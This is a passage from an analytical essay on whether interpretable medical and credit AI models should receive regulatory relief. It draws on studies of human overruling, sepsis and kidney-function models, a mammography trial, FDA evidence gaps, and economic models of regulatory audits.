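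The list of five did worst, although the FDA's 2022 guidance had favoured lists over single answers because of concerns about automation bias. The researchers suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result justifies testing lists but not yet banning them.

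AI explanations also improved laypeople's performance in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025), where 4,302 online workers classified written radiology reports as normal or abnormal.

### Deciding when to overrule

A reviewer who catches errors can still make decisions worse if she also overrules correct outputs. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. She corrects 25 of these but also overrules 4 percent of the 950 correct ones, which adds 38 new errors and raises the total from 50 to 63. The more accurate the tool, the more selective she has to be. Participants in Poursabzi and colleagues' first experiment would have done better on ordinary apartments, on average, by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

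People who can inspect a model may be tempted to overrule it too often. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* on research suggesting that workers may be more inclined to question an algorithm's advice when they can see how it works.

Evidence from lending is more favourable. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators using an already accurate algorithm could see the main factors behind its recommendations. Lu described the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were more often right when they did. They did best when they overruled it mainly when its factors seemed to contradict each other. This reduced wrongful refusals without significantly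 increasing bad loans. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

*1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang's field experiment at an Asian microloan company, found that evaluators made better decisions and showed less gender bias when they had both explanations and a large amount of information. More information had seemed to overwhelm the people pricing apartments, but these evaluators were professionals, and the explanations appear to have made them rethink what they knew.

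People can also use an explanation to judge their own limits, which doesn't require finding a fault in any particular output. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could make a prediction themselves or leave it to an AI. Those who first read an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and therefore at deciding which tasks to hand over.

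### Reasons that persuade and reasons people avoid

A fluent, persuasive explanation can make a recommendation look more competent than it is and can lead people to trust it even when it is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this the "white box paradox."

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, studied this at MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for social projects and so does work similar to that of public grant offices. They had 72 experts and 156 other screeners decide which of 48 health equity proposals should advance. In some conditions, screeners saw GPT-4's recommendation, alone or with written reasons. On subjective criteria, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons, and experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

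The study's early draft did not establish whether following GPT-4 more often was a mistake. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a newer version that compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. GPT-4's recommendations improved decisions when they came without reasons, but not when reasons were included, because screeners were then less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it wrongly rejected a good proposal.

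In a more hopeful result from the draft, screeners who clicked more while considering a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen reasons. Careful reading may have made them sceptical, but people who already had doubts may also have clicked more.

Other reviewers may never open the explanation, but people who see one can act on it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided who should get a real $10,000 loan. Participants were more likely to overrule the AI when an explanation showed that it had penalised non-White or female borrowers. People with no training could therefore recognise a harmful pattern when the explanation stated it plainly and they already believed such a pattern was wrong.

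In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 percent of participants looked at the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see explanations. Participants who earned more if the loan was repaid were especially likely to avoid the explanations. The difference between them and other participants almost vanished when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender. Paying people to be right made them more careful in the mazes, but here a bonus for repayment gave them a reason not to look at the explanations.

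In another of Chan's experiments, the AI had labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants could pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent, although it should have risen, because the explanation would now show whether they could disregard the label. It rose only when the researchers explained this reasoning to them. One of the best arguments for human review is that people have information the model lacks, but these participants did not see that an explanation would help them use it.

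### Experts who look for flaws

The strongest support for premise 3 comes from experts who looked for a systematic flaw. Poursabzi and colleagues found that a model overvalued bathrooms, and doctors recognised that a pneumonia model wrongly treated asthma as protective. In both cases the model was small enough to read, and the readers knew the subject well enough to see that a pattern was absurd. They could also take as long as they needed, with no patient or customer waiting.

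However, these are mostly accounts of successful searches, and nobody knows how many flaws other experts have missed. Anthropic's auditing exercise is better evidence because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, but four teams and one flaw are too few to show how often experts succeed. A fair test would give many auditors a set of models, some sound and some with planted flaws, and compare the auditors who could inspect the models with those who could only run them.

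For now, premise 3 is reasonable for a subject expert who has time to examine a small model. It is also reasonable for a busy professional if the explanation lets her confirm the answer itself with little effort and she has something to lose by being wrong. The lending experiments suggest that trained evaluators can sometimes do well without all of these conditions. The evidence is mostly against the premise for a clinician who has a few minutes and a heatmap or a list of factors.

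### A usability test for catching errors

These results vary so much between tools that a regulator could sensibly ask for each tool to be tested, and the test has to include wrong outputs. Asking users whether they understand the tool would not be enough, since the people who best understood the apartment model were no better at correcting its errors.

A developer could randomly divide typical users into three groups. One would work without the tool, another would see its outputs, and the last would see its outputs and the explanation. All users would have as much time as they get at work. The regulator would choose the errors, so that the developer couldn't pick obvious ones, and would include both systematic flaws and isolated mistakes. The regulator would then measure how many wrong outputs people corrected and how many right ones they overruled. The explanation deserves credit only if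 the last group does better than the group that saw outputs alone.

The test doesn't have to be huge if the benefit is large. If people catch 40 percent of errors without the explanation and 60 percent with it, about 95 judgements of wrong outputs in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each clinician saw four wrong outputs, each group would need about 24 clinicians, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Detecting an improvement from 40 to 45 percent would take about 16 times as many judgements.

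A harder problem is that people who know they are in a test expect mistakes. If 30 percent of the outputs are wrong, participants will soon become suspicious, whereas a doctor whose tool errs once in 100 cases may have stopped checking months ago. The developer could reduce this problem by placing a few errors among many correct outputs and repeating the test after users have grown used to the tool. Even then, a good result would apply only to the kinds of error tested.

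Few developers could supply such evidence today. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans at the bedside or in clinics. Only two gave explanations to the clinicians who used the tools, and none examined whether clinicians understood the explanations or made different decisions because of them.

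## Whether interpretability can replace evidence from outcomes

A reviewer who does well on such a test has shown that she can catch certain faults by inspecting a model. Relief also depends on premise 4 of the safety argument, that the regulator needs less evidence of other kinds once the reviewer has approved a model. Developers would most like to cut outcome evidence, because it is usually the slowest and most expensive kind to collect.

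### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose a hospital is considering a ten-item score for a patient's risk of readmission within a month. A reviewer can see immediately if one of the items is religion, which the hospital forbids its staff to consider. She can also see that a high fever lowers the score and ask why. If she also has the developer's documentation, she may learn that the score predicts which patients the hospital billed for a second stay, so it doesn't count readmissions to other hospitals. An accuracy test could miss all these faults, because the test patients usually come from the same records that the developer used to build the score.

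Someone can't tell by reading a readmission score whether its probabilities are right for a new group of patients. A score is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent return to the hospital. Suppose that is true in the city where the developer built the score, but only 12 percent of such patients return at a rural hospital, because many live hours away. The score looks the same in both places, and it also looks the same if a hospital starts phoning patients after they go home and fewer need to return. To check whether the probabilities are right, someone has to count the patients who return.

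Reading the model also can't show how people will respond to the score. Nurses might ignore it, or watch the flagged patients so closely that they neglect the others. A tool can make clinicians less accurate even when it comes with explanations, as the trial with a deliberately biased model showed. To find out whether the tool helps patients, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians had it with similar patients whose clinicians did not.

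An auditor can test even a neural network for use of a forbidden input by switching that input, as with gender in the credit model, so reading the model helps less here than it seems to. Reading is most useful for finding faults that nobody would think to test for, such as fever lowering the score.

### The case for judging medical AI by its results

Doctors and philosophers have argued for years about whether medical AI needs to be explainable if it demonstrably works. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes an opponent, the philosopher Alex London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy. London points out that doctors have long used treatments without fully understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century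 before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain why it works.

Medical treatments have also had convincing rationales that turned out to be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, because they believed that taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. Randomised trials later found that women lived just as long after smaller operations. A reviewer who judged the larger operation by its rationale alone would probably have approved it.

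Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how an opaque model works. They want regulators to focus on how a system performs in the hands of its intended users, and to put more emphasis on well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Doctors already trust many drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, because they know the FDA and other experts have examined the evidence.

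Their main criticism does not apply to a points score, because its explanation is the model itself. They would require an interpretable model for some decisions, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, even if it were somewhat less accurate. But their reason is fairness to the patients, which belongs with the argument about what people are owed and does not support the idea that a readable model needs less testing.

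Ghassemi and colleagues, who have called explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients, take a position between the two sides. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accept that explanations can help people study a model's overall behaviour, but argue that in a single case a doctor often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mostly a problem with images. What a doctor sees in a highlighted patch of a scan may not be the feature the model used, whereas a high glucose level in a patient's record has a clear meaning.

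### What the defenders of explanation reply

Cinà and colleagues think every medical tool should be thoroughly evaluated, whether or not anyone can explain it. They do not want explanations to replace trials, and they regard the choice between the two as a false one. They argue for explanation because trials are slow and expensive, often enrol patients unlike those in ordinary practice, and can quickly go out of date.

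Tests on existing records are cheaper than trials, but *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a 2026 review of the research, notes that developers mostly validate medical AI on data much like its training data. A model can therefore pass these tests and still fail at another hospital. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would also have passed them.

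Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial starts. Suppose a company has ten candidate models, a trial of each would cost $2 million, and its doctors use explanations to reject three. The company saves $6 million, and every model that reaches patients has still been through a full trial. Cutting the cost of evidence this way is probably the best argument in the debate for building interpretable models, but it requires no regulatory relief and gives a regulator no reason to shorten the remaining seven trials.

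Hatherley and colleagues make a different objection, which is that an accurate model doesn't necessarily help patients. Doctors may reject the advice of a system they find opaque, even after seeing it perform well. Suppose doctors working alone make the right diagnosis 75 percent of the time. An opaque tool is right 90 percent of the time, but they follow it in only 40 percent of cases, while a readable tool is right 86 percent of the time and they follow it in 80 percent. If they choose those cases at random, their overall accuracy is

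opaque tool: 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75 = 81 percent

readable tool: 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 75 = 83.8 percent

The less accurate tool gives better results, but if training persuaded doctors to follow the opaque tool in 80 percent of cases too, they would be right 87 percent of the time. Nobody can tell from either model how often doctors will follow it, so this objection calls for more demanding outcome evidence, gathered from people using the tool. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make a clinician and an AI more accurate together, and that claim calls for the same kind of evidence.

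Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, come closest to discussing relief directly. They classify systems by explainability and validation. They consider an explainable system without full validation unsuitable for high-stakes use, but suggest letting its developers test it in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting with fewer compliance requirements. This relief is temporary and is meant to produce the missing evidence.

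### Where the comparison with medicines fails

The comparison with aspirin and lithium shows that people can reasonably use something they don't understand. It is a weaker defence of opaque models in general, partly because the FDA requires clinical trials before it approves a new drug, while most AI medical devices reach the US market without them.

A medicine is also more stable than a model. An aspirin tablet contains the same chemical in Michigan as in Georgia, although patients may respond to it differently. A model's inputs depend on how each hospital orders tests and records the results, so its behaviour can change when a laboratory switches equipment or a company updates its software. A trial of one version of a model at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about other hospitals than a drug trial would be.

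Cinà and colleagues add that medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that an operator must recognise and control. They also question whether ignorance of a drug's mechanism is worth copying, since doctors would be better off knowing why a treatment works. Both points are reasonable, but neither conflicts with the view that a tool has to work. Radiographers, for example, test their machines regularly even though they understand them.

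### A simple sepsis score that did badly

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model to warn staff about sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a penalised logistic regression, which is a logistic regression with a limit on how large the weights can grow. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

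Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) gives their result, an AUC of 0.63, which was much worse than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent, even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of stays. Only about one in eight of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

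The model had a simple form, but it was proprietary, so doctors could not examine it as they could a published score. Its failure is therefore good evidence against giving regulatory relief to simple techniques, as the wide reading of the EU guidelines would do for logistic regression. It is weaker evidence against relief for models that people can read.

Inspecting the model might even have helped to reveal its flaws. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model did badly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to be useful. A doctor with a list of the inputs could have pointed this out. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate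 than claimed*, one of the researchers also criticised the model's target, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

But a doctor who had spotted both problems couldn't have predicted an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, or known whether the model was good enough to use despite its faults. The model's weights were the same at every hospital, so reading them could not have explained why it performed much better at some than at others.

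Epic released a second version in 2022, using boosted trees, which are much harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site and on every measure.

| Health system | AUC of the new version | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
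|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic changed several things at once, so the improvement doesn't prove that complexity helped. The new version trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). A logistic regression with the same changes might have done nearly as well. Still, a rule that lightened the burden on the simpler version would have favoured the worse product, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

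A hospital can learn the scores in the column only from its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and nothing in the model would have shown this. Even these results don't establish whether the alerts save lives, which is the most important question, because Wong and colleagues did not design their study to test that.

### A race term that everyone could see

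Laboratories use a published equation to estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine in a patient's blood. An equation from 1999 raised the estimate by about 21 percent if the patient was Black, and a widely used successor from 2009 raised it by 15.9 percent. Any doctor could read this adjustment in the equation, and many learned about it in training.

The adjustment could delay care. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. If the 2009 equation gave 18 without the race term, a Black patient's result would be 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9, and she could not start accumulating time until her kidneys got worse. In 2021, 22 years after the first of these equations, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new one without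 race.

The developers openly and deliberately included the race term because Black participants in their studies had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. Many doctors accepted that reason. Critics replied that race is a crude substitute for whatever causes the difference, and that the adjustment made it harder for Black patients to get treatment. The equation's readability made the term easier to debate but did not settle the debate, and laboratories kept using the term in the meantime.

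Researchers needed measurements to find out how removing the race term would affect accuracy. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared it and the 2009 equation with direct measurements of kidney function. The 2009 equation overestimated function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new equation underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Doctors still had to decide which errors were more acceptable, but they could not have learned the size of the errors by reading either equation.

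### An opaque system with a randomised trial

The Swedish mammography trial is the opposite case. About 106,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or in the usual way, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI, a neural network, rated the risk of cancer, and the programme used the rating to decide whether one or two radiologists should read the images. Radiologists could see the rating and the areas the network had marked, but not how the network reached them.

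Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, were 12 percent less common, although the difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown a 44 percent reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

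There had been good reason to worry about such a system, because in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists reading mammograms. The Swedish trial could not show how often this happened, but it measured the overall result in ordinary screening, including the effect of any mistakes the AI caused. Inspecting the network could not have provided that measurement, even if the network had been as simple as a six-item score.

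The trial also illustrates the defenders' complaints. It started in 2021, so the full results took almost five years, and a developer may update its software several times in that period. It took place in one country with a well-organised screening programme, and it has not shown that the system reduces deaths from breast cancer, which would require longer follow-up. But these are limits on what the trial established, and a hospital elsewhere could test the system on its own patients without being able to interpret how it works.

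### How many test cases an inspection is worth

One way to make Premise 4 exact is to ask how many test cases a regulator could drop after a reviewer has approved a model. Suppose the regulator wants to be 95 percent sure that the model seriously harms fewer than 1 percent of patients, and suppose no one is harmed during the test. The number of cases the regulator needs depends on what it believed about the model before the test.

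Statisticians describe such a belief with a probability distribution called a prior. A regulator who knows nothing about the model might use the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), which treats every harm rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If a trusted reviewer has approved the model, the regulator might use Beta(1,100), which favours low rates. For any prior of the form Beta(1,b), the probability that the harm rate is below r after n cases without harm is

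1 − (1 − r)ᵇ⁺ⁿ

With r = 0.01, this reaches 95 percent when b + n is 299. The regulator therefore needs 298 cases if it starts from the uniform prior and 199 if it starts from Beta(1,100), so the reviewer's approval reduces the number of cases needed by 99.

| Harm rate to rule out | Cases needed from Beta(1,1) | Cases needed from Beta(1,100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent or more | 298 | 199 |
| 0.1 percent or more | 2,994 | 2,895 |

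Inspection reduces the number of test cases by a third in the top row but by only about 3 percent in the bottom one. Inspection of this quality would therefore save little testing where the regulator is worried about rare harms. The smaller test also lets more bad models through. A model that harms 2 percent of patients has about a 1 in 400 chance of harming no one in 298 cases, and about a 1 in 56 chance of harming no one in 199.

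The calculation also assumes that the test patients resemble the patients the model will later be used on. If the test patients all come from one hospital, neither the 298 cases nor the reviewer's approval rules out a high harm rate at another.

The regulator can't choose the Beta(1,100) prior merely because the model is readable. This prior implies that about 63 of every 100 models that reviewers approve harm fewer than 1 percent of patients, and that only about 10 harm more than 2.3 percent. To justify it, someone would have to follow many approved models until their harm rates were known, along with similar models that nobody had inspected. If the uninspected models turned out equally safe, the regulator would have no reason to credit inspection for the low harm rates and could use the same prior for both groups.

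There seems to be no record of how often the models that experts approve after inspection turn out to be safe. The pneumonia and apartment examples and Anthropic's auditing exercise show only that experts can find flaws. If the right prior were Beta(1,10), inspection would be worth nine cases, but the present evidence isn't enough to tell whether it is worth nine or 99. A regulator could start to build a record by asking reviewers to write down their verdicts before the outcome data arrive, but it would still need those data.

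When a hospital's records already contain the outcomes, testing a model on 99 more cases may take only minutes, so regulatory relief would save almost nothing. Relief from a trial that has to recruit patients and follow them for years would save much more. But such trials mostly test how people use a tool and what happens to patients afterwards, and interpretability helps least with those questions.

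### How little outcome evidence devices have

Regulators may demand less outcome evidence from medical AI than the debate suggests. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) checked every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 for links to a public register of clinical trials and for published results.

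| Evidence | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A linked trial on the register | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| An evaluation of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes are those that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness and quality of life. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. A quarter had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported results for separate groups such as women or older people. The abstract describes the trials as prospective, meaning they followed patients forward in time, but the detailed results class four as retrospective. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

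Most of these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, where a developer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older product may not have had a clinical trial either. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one generation of devices to the next.

Some of the other 1,323 devices may also have been tested. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically search for unregistered studies, and manufacturers may have unpublished ones. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 devices when the FDA cleared them. Such studies can show that a device reads scans accurately without showing that patients benefit. The figures also include no comparison with devices that don't use AI, which may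 have similar gaps in evidence.

According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 60 of 950 authorised AI devices were involved in 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation, which suggests that more testing beforehand might have caught some of the problems.

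These findings are a problem for people who would judge opaque models by their results, because most opaque models on the market have no published results for patients. London wants better trials, as do Babic and colleagues, so they can consistently criticise this lack of evidence. But a developer can't use their argument to defend a device that has never had a trial. If the developer has shown only that the device resembles an older one, a doctor who can read a rival model may know more about that model's faults than anyone outside the company knows about the device's. It would be unfair to require a trial only for the readable model.

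The American figures are an equal problem for supporters of relief. A regulator that rarely requires outcome evidence can't safely accept inspection in its place, and reducing the present requirements might leave almost none. Cinà and colleagues write that thorough evaluation is often the default under current rules, but the figures show otherwise for effects on patients. The shortage of outcome evidence also makes it harder to find out how good reviewers are, since nobody can check their verdicts against unrecorded outcomes.

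Software products that qualify for the US exclusion are not among the 1,357, and nobody knows how many of the excluded products have had a trial.

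## How relief would change what developers build and disclose

If regulators started recording how often the models that reviewers approve turn out to be safe, the early record would cover developers who gained nothing by passing an inspection. Once approval brought lighter duties, developers would have a reason to build and present their models differently, and the earlier record might no longer apply. Premise 5 of the safety argument is that relief would not lead developers to feign interpretability or give up accuracy that users need. Economists have studied parts of this problem with formal models in which a company does whatever is most profitable under a given rule.

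### Why a regulator might audit the better company more

*Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models a company whose algorithm may break the law, perhaps without the company knowing. The company chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how much effort to put into making it comply. Explainability costs money or reduces accuracy, but it makes compliance easier because the company's staff can see what the algorithm is doing. A regulator chooses how often to audit and fines the company if an audit proves misconduct.

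An explainable algorithm may also be easier for auditors to understand. That is good for the public, but it gives a company with something to hide a reason to keep its algorithm opaque.

The regulator keeps increasing the frequency of audits until the cost of a little more auditing equals the harm it would prevent:

marginal audit cost = (1 − p)ηK

Here p is the chance that the company complies, η is the chance that an audit finds misconduct if there is any, and K is the harm misconduct would cause. Suppose K is 100 and auditing with frequency m costs 25m², so the marginal cost is 50m. The regulator then chooses m = 2(1 − p)η.

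| Company | p | η | Audit frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Explainable, but no easier to audit | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Explainable and easier to audit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

In the second row, the company gets relief without a law granting it. The regulator sees that the algorithm is explainable, infers that the company probably complies, and audits half as often. Lambin and Raizonville show that when explainability doesn't affect audits, requiring companies to disclose their algorithms' explainability always encourages them to invest in it.

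In the last row, the explainable company breaks the law half as often as the opaque one, yet the regulator audits it more, because each audit is three times as likely to find any misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville call this "regulatory opportunism". The chance of a fine is (1 − p)mη, which is 0.72 percent for the opaque company and 1.62 percent for the explainable one. A company that foresaw this might stay opaque, or even make its algorithm harder to understand.

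### A promise to audit less

Auditing both companies equally often would not solve the problem. If the regulator audited both at a frequency of 0.12, the explainable company would still have a 1.08 percent chance of a fine. Explainability would reduce the company's risk only if the regulator audited it at a frequency below 0.08.

At an audit rate of 0.08, the regulator would catch 7.2 percent of the explainable company's violations, compared with 3.6 percent of the opaque company's. In this example, the regulator can audit the explainable company less and still deter it more. This is a better argument for relief than the claim that readable models need less checking, because it depends on each check being more effective.

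The regulator will be tempted to break its promise. Uncaught harm and audit costs total 19.64 for the opaque company. For the explainable company, they total 9.44 if the regulator keeps its promise to audit at 0.08, and 9.19 if it goes back to 0.18. The regulator gains a great deal by persuading the company to become explainable, and could then gain slightly more by auditing it heavily. Companies that expect this won't believe the promise, so someone has to bind the regulator in advance. Lambin and Raizonville suggest that legislators change the regulator's objective so that it no longer depends on how effective audits are. A law capping the number of routine audits would be simpler, provided it left the regulator free to investigate after an injury or a complaint.

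*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) gives some support for announcing audit policy in advance. It models a different duty, removing a person's data from a trained model on request. Keeping inspection intensity secret helped the auditor enforce this duty, but announcing it was more cost-effective. Lambin and Raizonville also cite earlier work by the economist Anthony Heyes, in which frequent inspections encouraged concealment and thorough ones encouraged transparency. Both results fit a policy of fewer but deeper audits for companies that open their models to inspection.

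### What the audit model assumes

The worked example holds p fixed. In the full model, however, the company's effort and the regulator's audits depend on each other, so promising fewer audits would also somewhat weaken the company's reason to comply. The model assumes that audits never condemn an innocent company, that they happen before large-scale use, and that the regulator gives no weight to the company's profits.

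Two other assumptions matter more for relief. One is that the regulator can observe how explainable an algorithm is. A developer who could fake this would get fewer audits without complying any better. The other is that explainability makes compliance cheaper, which helps only if the company's staff want to know what the algorithm is doing. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that, in a condition of Chan's loan experiment that drew attention to fairness audits, people whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than people on neutral pay. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) describes assigning participants to the two kinds of pay at random, so the pay probably caused the difference. The participants were individuals making one decision, but a company's managers could have the same motive.

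Companies did not seem eager to invest in explainability when Lambin and Raizonville wrote. Their paper cites a 2019 McKinsey survey in which 39 percent of respondents recognised a lack of explainability as a risk and 21 percent were actively addressing it.

Their paper also considers remedies other than relief. If the regulator can find nothing at all in an opaque algorithm, the company invests in neither explainability nor compliance, and they recommend considering a minimum standard of explainability. They add that companies would have much more reason to make their algorithms explainable if they had to prove their innocence. Rudin's proposal shifts the burden in a similar way.

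The published version, Lambin and Raizonville's (2025) *From Black Box to Glass Box*, keeps the main conclusion and warns that audits may "stimulate the proliferation of black box algorithms". Which effect is stronger depends on how much explainability raises η. A regulator could measure this increase by giving auditors readable and opaque models with planted violations.

### Simple models or supervised complex ones

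A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by allowing only models that it can read in full. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024) work out when that would be worth the loss of accuracy.

In one model, a lender builds a credit score, and a regulator wants something slightly different from the score than the lender does, such as smaller gaps between groups. The regulator can see and control all of a simple score. If the score is complex, she sees only a summary of how it varies with a few chosen variables. She can dictate how it varies with those variables, and the lender decides the rest.

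When the two disagree about what the score should be, the regulator does better with the supervised complex model if and only if

disagreement that the summary misses < error of the best simple model

Both sides are average squared differences. The left side is how far the lender can still depart from the regulator's wishes, and the right side is how far the best simple model falls short of her ideal score. Suppose the simple model's error is 0.010. If the summary misses only 0.002 of the disagreement between lender and regulator, she should allow the complex model. But if their differences are spread over hundreds of variables, the summary might miss 0.015, and she should insist on the simple model.

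Limiting companies to transparent models is therefore inefficient when complex models predict much better and the companies' interests are either fairly close to the regulator's or differ in a way that is easy to summarise. The limit makes sense if the conflict is severe and hard to summarise, or if simple models lose little accuracy. Rudin's rule applies only when a readable model is just as accurate, so this result doesn't count against it.

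Sometimes the parties disagree only about which people matter most. A company may have designed a test for its own sample of patients, while a hospital cares about the patients it treats. Blattner and colleagues find that a simplicity rule can then only do harm. A flexible model can be accurate for each kind of patient, so it suits both parties, but a simple one has to trade accuracy for some patients against accuracy for others. This finding assumes plentiful data, and that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk in both places.

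### What to look at in a complex model

Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator should choose her summary based on what worries her. In their example, a lender scores people on past defaults and on whether they have a home equity line of credit. The credit line is a good sign when the economy is healthy and a bad sign in a downturn. The lender cares about the average effect, while the regulator worries about the downturn.

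A summary meant to capture as much of the score's behaviour as possible might focus on past defaults, on which the two already agree. The regulator would then learn a lot about the score but nothing about the disagreement. A summary of how the score treats home credit lines would capture less of that behaviour but give her the information she needs. Tools such as SHAP are often used to find the inputs that matter most overall, so they may lead a regulator to the wrong part of a model even when they are accurate.

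Blattner and colleagues tested this on the credit records of about 300,000 Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The complex score was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables, while the simple scores and the summaries each used five. The researchers estimated people's race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and assumed the lender approved anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying.

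| Score | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, unsupervised | 4.6 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, with a summary of average behaviour | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a summary aimed at group differences | 0.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

Both supervised complex scores had a smaller gap and a smaller error than either simple score. Aiming the summary at group differences removed almost all of the remaining gap, with little loss of accuracy.

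In a second exercise, the regulator cared about accuracy in a hypothetical downturn in which every recently rejected applicant would default. Without supervision, the complex score had an error of 0.1778, slightly worse than the 0.1752 of the regulator's preferred simple score. Supervision with a targeted summary cut its error to 0.1555, and a summary of average behaviour did nearly as well, at 0.1564. So a regulator that can't supervise complex models might reasonably prefer simple ones.

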